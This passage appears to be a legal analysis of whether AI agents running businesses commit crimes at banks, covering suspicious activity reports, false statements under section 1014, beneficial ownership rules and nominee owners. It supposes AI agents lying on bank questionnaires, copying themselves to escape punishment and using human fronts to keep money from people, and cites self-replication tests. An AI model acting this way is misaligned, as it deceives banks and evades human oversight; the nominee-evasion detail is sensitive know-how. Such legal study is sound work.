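| Agent exceeds a lawful goal | No | No | No | If she knew |
| User orders a crime | Yes | No | Possibly, for negligence | If she knew or avoided knowing |
| Unknown user | No | No | Unlikely | If she knew |
| Group of users | Depends on intent | No | Unlikely | If she knew or avoided knowing |
| Team of agents | Depends on intent | No | Very unlikely | If she knew |

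The case in the top row is closest to the deceived owner's. A user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and returns weeks later to find that it has set up a pyramid scheme using people it hired on Fiverr. She is shocked, and Krook concludes that she isn't liable because she never intended a crime.

By Krook's count, only one of the 20 outcomes is a clear case of liability, ten depend on knowledge, intent or negligence, and in nine the party is not liable. This count probably overstates the gap. Five of the outcomes belong to the AI, which nobody can prosecute in any scenario. The row for the unknown user also combines two different problems. A user who hides behind a shell company and orders a fraud has committed a crime, even if the police can't find her, and a bank that detects the fraud has a crime to report. The gap is real only where no human had the required state of mind, as with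 the deceived owner.

To close this gap, Krook proposes several new forms of liability. Users and helpers would face strict liability, meaning guilt without any mental element, for risks that are common knowledge. Deliberately bypassing an AI's safeguards would become an offense. Developers would face strict liability for large-scale public harm, and a court could treat a company with poor testing and safety practices as reckless. One model for users is the UK's Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of an animal known to be dangerous liable for the harm it does, even without fault.

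If strict liability covered false statements to banks, the deceived owner would be guilty of her agent's answer, and the bank would have an offender to report. But Krook concedes that the Animals Act test would depend on what the user could foresee, because an agent that has never misbehaved gives its user no warning. This version of strict liability would therefore apply mostly to owners who had some warning, and a recklessness offense would cover many of them anyway. Recklessness seems the better standard for financial crimes. It would cover an owner who knew that agents sometimes invent things but let hers write to the bank anyway, and not one who honestly had no idea.

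### Duties without personhood

A more direct solution would be to make the AI itself the offender. Krook argues against this, mainly because nobody knows how to punish an AI. A court could ban one running copy, but the user could then start another. Banning the whole model would also shut down many copies that did nothing wrong. An agent might also copy itself elsewhere before the punishment took effect.

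Companies might also use the AI to avoid liability. Air Canada argued that a piece of its software was legally separate from the airline and responsible for its own actions. The argument failed, and *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) warns against encouraging it, because the companies behind AI agents should be responsible for them. Qu and colleagues share this concern and suggest letting courts freeze or seize an agent's funds, while keeping the humans who enable or profit from the agent liable.

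O'Keefe and colleagues propose a middle position in which an AI agent would be a "legal actor", which has legal duties but need not have any rights. The law already allows the reverse, since a person in a coma has rights but no duties. They compare the agent to a knife that could tell it was about to be used for murder and could retract its blade, and say it would be reasonable to require such a knife to do so. The humans who build and direct agents would have to make sure that the agents follow the law.

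To establish the mental element, a court could infer what an agent "knew" from the information it received, or what it "intended" from its instructions and written reasoning. Or lawmakers could drop the mental element for AI agents. The article's example is an offense called "deceptive business practice*", where the asterisk distinguishes it from the human crime. An agent would commit it by making a false statement when a reasonable person with the same information would have expected harm. The reply to the bank's questionnaire might well meet that definition.

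According to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), some participants feared that the idea would draw attention away from developers, while others doubted that an AI could fairly have duties without some rights, such as the right to a lawyer. Many were skeptical of attributing mental states to AI systems at all, but most thought any such attribution should be based on what best explains the system's behavior. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) adds the technical objection that nobody writes a trained model's behavior line by line, so it is hard to build in compliance as one would with ordinary software.

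Some laws already apply without a guilty human mind. Lawfare notes that the European Commission's guidelines on banned AI practices cover systems that manipulate people even if no human intended it. Kolt cites California and New York laws on advanced AI that refer to conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Neither state's list includes lying to a bank, but similar wording in the SAR rules could be useful because it would oblige banks to report such conduct by an AI without having to find a guilty human.

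### Does a report need an offender?

FinCEN's rule (eCFR) covers suspicious transactions "relevant to a possible violation of law or regulation", wording that comes from the statute, as quoted in a 1996 Federal Register notice (govinfo). The regulators set a $25,000 minimum for reporting crimes without a suspect, so a bank may have to report a crime without knowing who committed it. It is less clear whether the duty applies when no person committed one.

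The argument for reporting anyway is that the duty depends on suspicion. A bank that sees a false answer on a questionnaire will suspect a human liar. If that suspicion meets the rule's other conditions, the bank must file, even if it turns out that no human lied. In ordinary cases, too, banks report suspected fraud long before anyone has proved intent. A bank would also find it very difficult to rule out a human liar, since somebody must have set up the agent and given it access to the account.

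FinCEN's limbs also support this side of the argument. The evasion limb covers transactions "designed to evade" the rules and doesn't specify who must have designed the transaction. If an AI splits up payments to stay below a reporting threshold, it would be odd to say the pattern has no design. The limb on transactions with no apparent lawful purpose doesn't mention a crime or an offender.

The opposite case is strongest under the regulators' rule, which requires a known or suspected "Federal criminal violation". The $25,000 provision, as published in the eCFR, applies even if the bank has "no substantial basis for identifying a possible suspect". This covers offenders the bank can't identify, but it doesn't make an act a crime if there was no offender. If the offense requires knowledge and the bank correctly concludes that no human knew, there was no criminal violation. A bank might reach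 this conclusion if a customer died and her agent kept working and answering the bank's emails. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) leaves open whether the law should ever recognize an agent that has outlived its human principal as a person. Until the law does, there may be no crime in such a case, even if the account looks strange to the bank.

I.e., the argument against reporting is sound, but few banks will ever know enough to rely on it.

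### The deceived owner and her bank

Suppose the bank notices that logins to the company's account come from a data center at all hours, which doesn't fit with a woman writing all the code herself. It might suspect that she lied on the questionnaire or that a thief has taken over her account. Either would be a suspected federal crime, and more than $5,000 passes through the account every month. If the bank treats those deposits as part of the violation and regards her as a possible suspect, it has 30 days to file a report.

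Now suppose a compliance officer phones her within that time. She says, truthfully, that she gave an agent access for a side project and didn't know it was answering the bank's questions. If the officer believes her and finds no other human involved, the bank no longer suspects a crime, so the regulators' rule doesn't require it to file. FinCEN's rule probably doesn't apply either, because the clients are paying for real work and the bank now has a reasonable explanation for the account's activity. The bank may still file voluntarily. But if she doesn't return the call in time, the bank still suspects a crime and must file, even though it knows less about what happened.

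The deceived owner's business has given a bank false information, yet it may not have committed an offense. This is a problem for the claim that AI-controlled earning always involves a crime. But if she leaves the agent in charge of answering the bank's emails after the phone call, and it gives another false answer, she will find it much harder to say that she didn't know.

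## Does opening an account require a lie?

A US bank must identify a new customer before it opens an account. An AI has no date of birth or taxpayer number, so it can't truthfully apply as itself. But it can give true answers about a person or company, which is normally what the bank asks for. So whether the application involves a crime depends mostly on whether a real person or company will own the account.

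### What the bank has to collect

Section 1020.220 of Title 31 (eCFR, *Customer identification program requirements for banks*) requires every bank to have a written program for identifying customers. The program must cover at least the items below. The last column shows what an AI could truthfully put if it applied in its own right.

| Item | A person | An LLC | An AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Her legal name | Its registered name | A product name or nickname |
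| Date of birth | Required | Not required | None |
| Address | A home or business street address | A place of business or other physical location | A data center, perhaps |
| Identification number | A taxpayer number or, for a foreigner, a passport or similar number | A taxpayer number | None |

The bank must collect this information before it opens the account, but can verify it within a reasonable time afterwards. It might look at a person's driver's license or compare her answers with a credit bureau's records. For a company, it might accept certified articles of incorporation. The bank needs a "reasonable belief" that it knows the customer's true identity, which is well short of certainty. Its program should set out how a customer may use the account while the bank is verifying her identity, and when the bank should close the account or file a SAR if it can't.

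An LLC can meet these requirements without telling the bank who makes its decisions. Under this rule, the bank has to look into the individuals who control a company's account only in some riskier cases, when it can't verify the company in the usual ways. (Separate rules deal with beneficial owners.)

One part of the rules could let a person open an account for an AI without lying. Wolters Kluwer's *"Customer Identification Program" or CIP* notes that the definition of "customer" covers accounts for an entity that is not a legal person, such as a civic club. The individual who opens the account counts as the customer, so the bank records her details and not the club's. An AI isn't a legal person either. If a bank treated it as such an entity, a woman who opened an account for her AI could truthfully give her own name and number. This reading is untested for I.T. systems, and the definition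 was presumably written with clubs in mind, not software.

The definition also leaves out people who already have an account, if the bank reasonably believes it knows who they are. A long-standing customer could therefore open a second account in her own name without repeating the identity check, and then let an AI use it.

### The offense of lying to a bank

The main federal offense is section 1014 of Title 18, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Loan and credit applications generally; renewals and discounts; crop insurance* (2025). The Ninth Circuit's *False Statement to a Bank or Other Federally Insured Institution*, a model instruction for juries in the western states, breaks it into three elements:

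1. The defendant made a false statement to a federally insured institution.
2. She knew that it was false.
3. She made it to influence what the institution did.

The prosecutor doesn't have to show that the bank believed her or risked losing money. The maximum penalty is 30 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

The offense is therefore complete once she makes the statement, even if the bank notices that her driver's license is fake and turns her away. But the minimums in the regulators' reporting rule are amounts of money, and a rejected application may not involve any. If it doesn't, the bank probably doesn't have to report the federal crime it detected.

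Section 1014 doesn't require materiality either, so a false statement can violate it even if it couldn't have affected the bank's decision. The U.S. Supreme Court settled this in *United States v. Wells* (1997). Jerry Wells and Kenneth Steele part-owned a company that leased office copiers and sold the future lease payments to banks. Prosecutors accused them of hiding the company's duty to service the copiers and of giving a bank guaranties with their wives' forged signatures. The Court pointed out that the statute covers "any" false statement and doesn't mention materiality. When Congress created the statute in 1948 by merging 13 older provisions, it dropped the materiality requirement that three of them had contained.

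The majority expected this to make little practical difference, because people who lie to influence a bank usually lie about something bankers care about, and a prosecutor will find it hard to prove that purpose if the statement was trivial. Justice Stevens dissented, partly because he thought it quite common to flatter bank officers. On his reading of the majority's rule, an applicant who falsely praised a loan officer to win favor could face 30 years in prison. This worry is more realistic when a language model writes the application, because models readily write pleasantries. An owner would come close to his example if she read her agent's application, saw that it falsely described her as a lifelong admirer of the bank, and sent it anyway to improve her chances.

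### Does it apply if nobody wants a loan?

The AI's programming business needs a bank account to receive $12,000 a month, but it doesn't need to borrow. Section 1014's heading refers to loans and credit, but its text covers a bank's action on "any application", among other things. Courts have disagreed about whether that includes an application for an ordinary account.

Most of the appeals courts that had considered the issue by 2002 read the statute broadly. In *United States v. Allan Boren* (Silverman, 2002), a man got a $1 million bank check from Citibank, gave it to a Las Vegas casino to gamble with, and lost. Prosecutors alleged that he then told the bank the check was missing so that it would stop payment. The trial judge threw out the false-statement charges, seeing no clear sign that Congress wanted to make ordinary retail banking a federal criminal matter. The Ninth Circuit reinstated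 them. Judge Silverman counted at least six other circuits that did not limit the statute to lending. One of them, the Sixth, had held in *United States v. Wade* (2001) that an application for a checking account is an "application" under the statute.

Two circuits had disagreed. In 1982 the Second, which includes New York, held that the application must relate to a loan or other credit, and in 1994 the Fifth, which includes Texas, limited the statute to lending. As a result, using a false name on a checking account application was a section 1014 offense in Ohio but probably not in New York. Someone who did so in New York could still face charges under other laws, including those on identity documents.

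A later Ninth Circuit case, *United States v. Taylor* (Schroeder, 2015), comes closer to AI-controlled earning because the customer used only his own money. Lloyd Taylor took the identities of children who had died before they received Social Security numbers, and used them to get driver's licenses and open bank accounts. In 2009 he bought six cashier's checks totaling $348,050. He was hiding money from the tax authorities and wanted the checks to buy gold. Taylor argued that the banks had never been at risk, which was true, since he was moving his own funds between accounts he had created. The court upheld his convictions anyway. Judge Schroeder reasoned that Congress could reasonably want banks to know who their customers are, whether or not the banks stand to lose money.

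*Taylor* strongly supports the view that using a false identity is a crime even if the customer takes nothing from the bank. It gives weaker support to the view that opening the account is enough, because the court also relied on the cashier's checks, which are promises by the bank itself to pay. The bank discovered the scheme and reported it to the federal authorities, which makes *Taylor* one of the few cases here in which anyone noticed.

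### Answers that are true but misleading

A careful applicant might try to avoid the offense by saying nothing false. Patrick Thompson's phone call to a loan servicer tested roughly this approach. He had borrowed $110,000 from a bank in 2011, $20,000 in 2013 and $89,000 in 2014, for a total of $219,000. The bank failed, and in 2018 the servicer, acting for the FDIC, sent him a bill for $269,120.58 including interest. Thompson called to dispute the amount and told the agent that he had no idea where the figure came from and that he thought he had borrowed $110,000.

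Thompson had borrowed $110,000, as he said, but he had then borrowed more. A jury convicted him under section 1014, and two lower courts upheld the verdict because his statements were at least misleading. In March 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning in *Thompson v. United States*. The statute covers only false statements, and a misleading statement can be true. Section 1014 therefore doesn't apply to a statement that misleads by leaving something out, unless the statement itself is false.

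But the Court sent the case back instead of acquitting him, so that the lower court could decide whether a reasonable jury could find the statements false in context. Thompson accepted that context matters, and conceded that the same answer would have been false if someone had asked him whether he borrowed $269,000. Justice Alito gave the example of a child who has eaten all twelve cookies on a plate and, when her mother asks whether she ate them all, replies that she ate three. That is true, but as an answer to that question it means she ate *only* three. Justice Jackson thought that the jury had already found Thompson's statements false and that the lower court had little left to do except affirm.

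This gives an AI some room to leave things out, but less than it might seem. Suppose an application has a box for the type of business, and the AI fills in "custom software". The answer leaves out that no human writes the code, but the bank didn't ask, and the omission doesn't make the answer false. Now suppose the bank asks who writes the code, and the AI replies that the owner has twelve years of experience as a programmer. She may have that experience, but in context the reply means that she writes the code, and a jury could well find it false.

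The case is harder if the form has a box to confirm that "no other person will have access to this account". If the owner ticks it and gives the login to an AI, her statement is literally true, because an AI is not a person. She could argue that *Thompson* protects her. A prosecutor would answer that the bank obviously wanted to know whether anyone or anything else would be operating the account. I think the prosecutor has the stronger argument if the owner understood the question that way, but the wording leaves room for dispute. A bank could avoid the problem by asking directly whether software will make decisions about the account.

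Some actions aren't statements. In *Williams v. United States* (1982), the Supreme Court overturned a section 1014 conviction for depositing bad checks, because a check doesn't assert a fact and so can't be true or false. The same reasoning probably applies to an AI that enters the owner's password and orders a payment, because nobody has told the bank that the owner is at the keyboard, even if the bank assumes she is.

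A true but misleading answer may still break another law, since a half-truth can be fraud. UK law is also stricter about carefully worded answers. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a representation is false if it is "untrue or misleading" and the person making it knows that it is or might be. The prosecutor must also prove dishonesty and an intention to gain or cause loss in money or other property, which could be difficult if the applicant only wanted an account for honest earnings.

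### Is it bank fraud to deposit your own earnings?

Bank fraud, section 1344 of Title 18, covers schemes to defraud a bank and schemes to use false statements or promises to obtain money or property that a bank owns or holds. Unlike section 1014, it requires the false statement to be material. Under the Ninth Circuit's instruction on false promises, the statement must tend to influence, or be capable of influencing, the bank "to part with money or property".

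This is hard to apply to the AI's business. The clients pay $12,000 into the account and the AI later spends some of it, so the bank has paid out only money that it owed.

Douglas Hord, a Texas lawyer, opened a trust account, supposedly for a client's estate, and deposited a series of bogus checks. In *United States v. Hord*, Judge Barksdale (1993) explained that the government had conceded that opening the account was only preparation for the fraud. Each deposit carried out the fraud, because the bank might have given Hord credit for a worthless check. The programming clients' payments are genuine, so the business's conduct resembles, at most, Hord's opening of the account and not his deposits.

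Older decisions would make this conclusion easy to reach. Judge Higginbotham (2001), in *United States v. Odiodio*, reversed bank fraud convictions because the government hadn't shown that the defendants put insured banks at risk of loss. Syfert's *United States v. Edward Otis Orr*, a list of cases that cite an earlier bank fraud decision, quotes a similar 2003 Fourth Circuit ruling. But the Fourth Circuit held in the same ruling that section 1014 requires no such risk.

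The Supreme Court has since weakened these decisions. In *Shaw v. United States* (2016), it held that a scheme to defraud a bank doesn't require the bank to lose money or the defendant to intend a loss. Shaw, however, was taking money from another customer's account. In *Loughrin v. United States* (2014), the Court held that under the second part of the statute, the false statement must be what leads the bank, or someone else holding its property, to hand the property over.

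A prosecutor could still argue that money in an account legally belongs to the bank, so a customer who lied to open the account obtains bank property through that lie with every withdrawal. I don't find this very convincing. The lie got the customer an account, but the bank pays out because the clients' money came in. The argument would be much stronger if the AI used a false identity to get an overdraft, a credit card or even a $300 bonus for new business customers, since the bank would then be giving up its own money.

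For bank fraud, the false statement also has to reach a bank. In December 2025 the Seventh Circuit reversed bank fraud convictions in a scheme to bill a housing authority for fictional maintenance work, because the government could not identify a false statement made to a bank. ISBA's *U.S. v. Robinson* (2025), a summary by the Illinois State Bar Association, notes that the wire fraud convictions stood. If the AI lied only to its clients, its business might be liable for wire fraud but not bank fraud.

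### Invented and stolen identities

Whether the two identity offenses apply depends on whose identity the applicant uses. Section 1028 of Title 18 criminalizes several acts involving false identity documents, including making them. It also criminalizes using a real person's identifying details without lawful authority in connection with a federal crime or a state felony.

Aggravated identity theft, section 1028A, adds two years in prison to the sentence for certain felonies, including bank fraud and most of the false-statement offenses in the same chapter of the code as section 1014. It applies only if the defendant used another person's identity during the felony and in relation to it. Taylor's convictions for this offense lengthened his sentence by two years.

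The Supreme Court has narrowed section 1028A twice. In *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009), it held that the defendant must know that the identity belongs to a real person. In *Dubin v. United States* (2023), it held that the misuse of the identity must be at the heart of what makes the conduct criminal. *Dubin* is of little help to someone who opens an account as somebody else, because the lie is about identity. *Flores-Figueroa* could help a user who tells an AI to make up a Social Security number. If the number turns out to belong to a real person, the user has probably not committed aggravated identity theft, because he didn't know that it did.

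Using a false Social Security number can still be a separate crime, whether or not the number belongs to anyone. Judge Gould describes the case of Christine McCormac, whom a jury convicted of using a false number, committing bank fraud, and making false statements in a loan application.

In April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests of the abilities an AI would need to copy itself without human help. The best model did well on most of the groups of tasks, but models struggled with the checks that financial firms use to identify customers. Agents are much more capable now, so the result is weak evidence about late 2026. Better performance would make using a false identity easier and harder for the bank to notice, but it would still be a crime. If a business has a real owner, she can show the bank her own passport, so the business doesn't need an agent with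 this ability.

### The five owners at the bank

The informed owner has no reason to lie. She applies in her own name or her company's, gives true details and later lets the AI use the account. The AI can even fill in the form, as long as the answers are correct. If the bank's terms forbid her to share her login, she may be breaking them and the bank could close the account, but breaking a contract is not the same as making a false statement. She would be at legal risk if she assured the bank that she alone would operate the account when she had already decided to hand it over. Otherwise, her case is a counterexample to the claim that an AI can't get a bank account without a crime.

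The deceived owner is in a similar position when she opens the account. If she tells the bank that she expects $500 a month from a side project, and a year later the AI is bringing in $12,000, her estimate doesn't become a lie. Justice Alito noted that juries in some circuits are told a statement is false if it was "untrue when made". There is more of a problem if the agent opens a second account in her name without asking. Her name, birth date and number are all correct, but she hasn't applied for anything. A human who did this to her could be guilty of identity theft. If no human knew, there may again be no offense.

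Giving a bank a false identity is a crime from the first form if any human knows about it, even if the AI fills in the answers. If the AI invents the owner on its own, there is again a responsibility gap, though the bank could not tell from the form which case it was dealing with.

An AI that earns only through a wallet doesn't have to answer a bank's questions. It also avoids section 1014 unless it tries to influence a federally insured bank or another institution the statute lists. Cryptocurrency exchanges are usually not on that list, so section 1014 usually doesn't cover a lie to one. However, exchanges must identify their customers, and lying to one may break other laws.

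The owner in name only presents a genuine passport, a real address and her own taxpayer number, so everything she tells the bank under the identification rule is true and can be verified. She may get through the whole application without a false statement unless the bank asks who really owns or controls the company. If somebody else applies with her details and her permission, even the identity theft charge is uncertain, because appeals courts have disagreed about whether consent is a defense.

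## Is it a crime to name a human as the owner?

An owner in name only can pass a bank's identity check with her own passport, but the bank also has to ask who owns and controls the company. Naming her as the owner is truthful if she really owns the company, even if she leaves every decision to an AI. If she has only lent her name, at least part of the answer is usually false, and anyone who knowingly gives a false answer to get the account may be committing the crime of lying to a bank.

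### Two tests and a signature

eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* (section 1010.230 of Title 31) requires a bank to identify the beneficial owners of a corporation, LLC or partnership that opens an account, meaning the humans who ultimately own or control it. Under the ownership test, the company names every individual who owns 25% or more of its equity. Under the control test, it names one individual with "significant responsibility to control, manage, or direct" it, such as a chief executive or an LLC's managing member. The same person can meet both tests, and the sole owner of the AI's programming business normally would.

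The ownership test counts indirect stakes. In an example from FinCEN's *CDD Rule FAQs* (CDD is customer due diligence), Betty owns 20% of a company through one holding company and 16⅔% through another. The company must name her because her total is 36⅔%, but it doesn't have to name Carl or Diane, who own 16⅔% each. A company with five owners at 20% each could truthfully leave the ownership part of the form empty. It would still have to name one human under the control test, so an AI can't avoid naming anyone by spreading the shares among many people.

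The individual who opens the account, who doesn't have to be an owner, certifies that the answers are correct to the best of her knowledge. A hired helper who believes forged papers about the owner certifies something false without knowingly lying. The AI can't certify the answers itself, because the rule calls for an individual. If it ticks the box in a woman's name without telling her, the bank has a form that looks complete but that no human has certified.

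The rule imposes duties on banks but does not make it a crime for a customer to give the wrong name. The most likely crime is therefore a false statement under section 1014, though some appeals courts have limited that section to loans.

### The owner who always agrees

Suppose the AI sends the informed owner a list of proposed jobs and purchases every Monday, and she approves all of them without changes. She meets the ownership test because she holds all of the company's equity. The control test depends on her responsibility for the company, and doesn't require her to think of the decisions herself. FinCEN expects the company to name a senior official who is responsible for how it is run and has access to information about its daily operations. She has both the responsibility and the access, and she can also reject the next list or close the account.

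If a human manager made all the decisions, the company could name the manager. When an AI makes them, the company can't name the AI, so the owner is the natural person to name.

The deceived owner is a harder case because she has stopped looking at her company. She could still log in whenever she liked, which helps her because FinCEN refers to access, not attention. Her answer was true when she gave it if she was running a small side project herself at the time. The rule doesn't tell customers to report later changes, though the bank's account agreement may. If she filled in the form again today, a prosecutor could argue that someone who hasn't looked at her company for a year isn't responsible for running it in any ordinary sense. But the prosecutor would have to show that she knew the answer was false, and most sole owners would assume they are in charge of their company.

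### The owner who lends her name

FinCEN says in its guidance and in the introduction to the 2016 rule that a company may not name a nominee, meaning someone who holds a stake on another person's behalf. It wants the ultimate owners, not "straw men". The rule's text doesn't mention nominees, so whether the answer is false depends on whom the woman on the form holds the stake for.

Suppose a developer pays her $500 a month, and they agree that the profits are his and that she will sign whatever he sends. The ownership test covers stakes held "through any contract, arrangement, understanding, relationship or otherwise", which describes his position well, so leaving him off the form makes the ownership answer false. The control answer is also false, because he runs the company. Both could be guilty if they knew this, and the Supreme Court's ruling in *Thompson* that a misleading but true statement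 doesn't violate section 1014 would be of little use to them.

Now suppose there is no developer, and the AI itself pays her the $500. The AI isn't a legal person, so it can't own equity or sue her if she breaks a promise never to touch the company's money. The company's papers make her the owner, and the law could treat nobody else as the owner. Her lawyer would therefore have a respectable argument that the ownership answer is literally true, and that *Thompson* protects it however misleading it is.

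It works much less well for the control test. She has no login, doesn't know the clients and never expected to decide anything. She could point out that she is listed as managing member in the company's papers, but a jury might well conclude that she had the title without the responsibility. The form makes no provision for a company with no human controller, so a truthful applicant would have no name to put in that part.

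A passive owner therefore differs from a false one mostly in what she has agreed to, and only slightly in how much she does. A passive owner could overrule the AI but doesn't bother, while a false owner has agreed not to overrule it or never had the means to.

| Variant | "She owns 25% or more" | "She has significant responsibility for running it" |
|---|---|---|
| Informed owner | True | True |
| Deceived owner | True | True at the start; doubtful after a year of neglect |
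| Owner in name only, for a hidden human | False | False |
| Owner in name only, with only the AI behind her | Arguably true | Probably false |
| False identity | False | False |
| Wallet only | No company, so no question | No company, so no question |

Who receives the profits matters less. FinCEN's overview page, *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*, describes beneficial owners as people who "own, control, and profit from" companies, but the rule has no separate test for profit. An owner who lets the AI spend every dollar on servers is still the owner. A share of the profits could, however, make somebody else an owner. If the AI's developer takes a fixed fee for software, he has no equity, but a permanent right to a third of the company's profits looks much more like a stake, and the company might have to name him.

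Trusts are an exception to the usual concern about people who hold property for others. If a trust owns 25% or more of the company, the rule treats the trustee as the owner, so listing a genuine trustee on the form is truthful. This wouldn't help someone who merely calls herself a trustee, and it is doubtful that anyone could set up an ordinary trust for an AI, because an AI can't own the benefit. The company would still need a human for the control test.

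### How hard is it to avoid the lie?

The simplest way to avoid this offense is to have a real owner and name her. A woman who does business in her own name, without forming a company, isn't asked who the owner is, because the rule covers only companies and similar entities. Some older companies may never have had to answer either, because banks had to start asking on May 11, 2018, and FinCEN doesn't require them to ask about accounts opened earlier unless they learn something that suggests the owner has changed.

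A real owner can take the $12,000 that comes in each month or shut the business down. An AI that wanted to keep the money out of human hands might prefer a front who promises to leave it alone, but this gives the AI little extra protection because it can't enforce her promise. A real owner who stays passive leaves the AI almost as free, and the bank gets a true answer about who owns the business.

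A hidden human has better reasons to lie. He may owe money, want to avoid tax, or have a record that would make the bank refuse him. False answers about who owns an AI-controlled business will therefore probably be given more often to keep a person hidden than to meet a need of the AI's.

### What changed in 2026

On February 13, 2026, FinCEN stopped requiring banks to identify a company's beneficial owners every time it opened an account. A bank must still check when a company opens its first account there, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the US government. The bank must also check if it learns facts that cast reasonable doubt on its existing ownership information, or if its own procedures for risky customers call for it. In that last case, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), the bank can rely on the information it has if the customer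 confirms, orally or in writing, that it is still correct.

Under the order, a company with a false owner that opens five accounts at one bank may now need only one false certification instead of five. But the bank also gets four fewer chances to notice that something is wrong. When a bank does ask for confirmation, an AI that handles the company's email could easily supply it. The AI's reply is true if the owner is real and nothing has changed. If she has since sold the company to a front, the AI has sent the bank a false statement, perhaps without any human knowing.

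Reporting to the government also changed. The Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in 2021, required companies to report their owners to FinCEN, and anyone who willfully gave false information faced up to two years in prison. FinCEN exempted US companies in March 2025, and its *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision* (2026) made the exemption final on August 14, 2026. Foreign companies that register to do business in a US state must still report their owners, except those who are US persons.

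The offense is still in the statute, but the AI's programming business is a US LLC, so it no longer has to make the filing in which someone would commit it. FinCEN also no longer collects the name of whoever files the papers to create a US company. If an AI agent prepares those papers, FinCEN has no record of who was behind the request, although the state and the filing service may have one.

The bank's own check remains. Sanneh (2026), in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*, noted in September that the Treasury was rewriting this check even though it had eliminated most ownership reporting to the government. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), a law firm's summary of the proposal that followed in November, describes three changes:

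- The relief from repeat checks would become a permanent part of the rule.
- A bank could not accept an Individual Taxpayer Identification Number in place of a beneficial owner's Social Security number.
- The rule would confirm that a bank may ask about an owner's immigration status and permission to work, if other risk factors justify it.

Banks already collect each owner's name, date of birth, address and an identification number, so the second change would affect only the last item. It would exclude some people who might lend their names for a fee, along with some honest owners. It would not stop a US citizen with a valid Social Security number from acting as a front. WilmerHale also notes that the changes would apply only to the rules on beneficial owners. Someone with only a taxpayer identification number could presumably still open an account in their own name.

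The proposal's three changes don't address who, or what, makes a company's decisions. But the proposal would state explicitly that banks can obtain additional information about beneficial owners to reduce risk, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026). A bank could use this to ask whether the owner runs the business herself, though it can already ask because FinCEN allows banks to set stricter policies than the rule requires.

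### Ownership declarations in the UK and the EU

The UK still requires companies to tell the government who controls them, which the US no longer requires of its own companies. A UK company must report each "person with significant control" to Companies House, the public register. This includes anyone who holds more than 25% of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of the board, or otherwise has significant influence or control. UK law treats a nominee's shares as belonging to the person she holds them for, so a nominee fronting for a hidden human could not argue that naming her as the owner is literally correct.

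In the UK, it is a crime to file, without a reasonable excuse, information that is materially misleading, false or deceptive. Doing so knowingly carries up to two years in prison. Because the offense covers misleading information, UK law does not have the gap that *Thompson* left in US law. Since November 2025, the UK has also been phasing in identity checks for directors and people with significant control. A person who acts as a director without verifying her identity commits an offense and can be fined.

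These checks are a serious obstacle to using an invented owner, but much less so to using a real woman who lends her name, because she can prove who she is. If only an AI is behind her, there is no other person to name under the rule on nominees, so the UK register, like the American bank form, doesn't reveal the AI.

An EU regulation on money laundering will apply directly in every member state from July 10, 2027, though each state sets its own penalties. It treats anyone who owns 25% or more of a company, or controls it by other means, as a beneficial owner. Nominee shareholders and directors will have to tell the company whom they act for, and the company will have to pass this on to the national register. A company that has tried every means of identifying a beneficial owner and failed must say so, explain why and give the details of its senior managers. A company that an AI controls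 might therefore have a truthful answer in the EU that the American form doesn't offer, though it would still need human managers to name.

### Could a bank tell a passive owner from a false one?

A US bank has to verify the identity of the person named as owner on the form, but not that she owns the company. Under eCFR's text of the rule, the bank may rely on the company's answer unless it knows facts that would reasonably call that answer into question. FinCEN adds that the bank need not investigate the ownership structure and can accept a photocopy of a driver's license. A front with a genuine license therefore passes this check as easily as a real owner.

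The bank could learn more by phoning her and asking what the company sells, who its largest client is and how much it earned last month. The informed owner can answer, but the deceived owner can't, although she is the true owner and has told no lies. A front might answer everything correctly, because the AI can listen to the call and put the answers on her screen. The questions therefore test how closely someone follows the business, not whether she owns it.

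The company's payments also give the bank some evidence. If the owner gets exactly $500 on the first of every month and the company spends the other $11,500 on servers and software, she may be collecting a fee for her name. But a real owner who pays herself a small salary and reinvests the rest would produce the same bank statement. Stronger evidence would be most of the money going to one person whose role is unexplained, since that person could be the hidden owner. If there is no human behind the front, the bank would see no such payments.

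It would be better for the bank to ask the named owner whether she has agreed to let anyone else, or any software, have the final say over the company or its money. A passive owner could truthfully answer no, but a front would have to admit the arrangement or lie. Although the bank still wouldn't know whether to believe a no, a direct lie is much easier to prosecute than a name on a form that might be literally correct.

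Under FinCEN's 2018 guidance, which RegAlert reproduces, a bank that reasonably suspects a customer of evading the ownership rules should consider refusing the account, closing it or filing a SAR. "Should consider" leaves the choice to the bank, unless the facts also meet the conditions for a compulsory report. Even a bank that suspects nothing must keep the ownership information for five years after the account closes. If the front later quarrels with the developer over her fee and goes to the police, the bank will probably still have the form she signed.

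## When does moving money require a license?

A business needs a money transmission license to move money for other people, but not to spend what it has earned. The AI's programming company can therefore collect $12,000 a month from its clients and pay its own bills without one. It would commit the offense of unlicensed money transmission only if it chose to move other people's money. An honest owner could commit this offense more easily than the other incidental crimes, because she can be guilty without knowing that a license exists.

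### What counts as money transmission

A money transmitter is one kind of money services business. eCFR's *§ 1010.100 General definitions* defines money transmission as accepting currency, funds or "other value that substitutes for currency" from one person and sending it to another person or place by any means. FinCEN treats cryptocurrency as such value. The rule covers businesses that operate wholly or substantially in the US, even if they do so irregularly or without forming a company. It sets no minimum amount for money transmitters, whereas a foreign currency dealer is covered only if it exchanges more than $1,000 for a customer in a day.

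Read literally, the definition would cover almost any shop, since a shop takes money from customers and sends some of it to suppliers. Several exceptions prevent this. The most useful one for the AI applies to a business that accepts and sends funds only as an integral part of selling goods or providing a service other than moving money.

A money transmitter must register with FinCEN within 180 days of starting business and run an anti-money-laundering program. Nearly every state also requires a license. Because money transmitters must file suspicious activity reports (SARs), an AI's company that began forwarding money for customers would have to monitor those customers and report suspicious transactions.

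### Section 1960 and what the defendant must know

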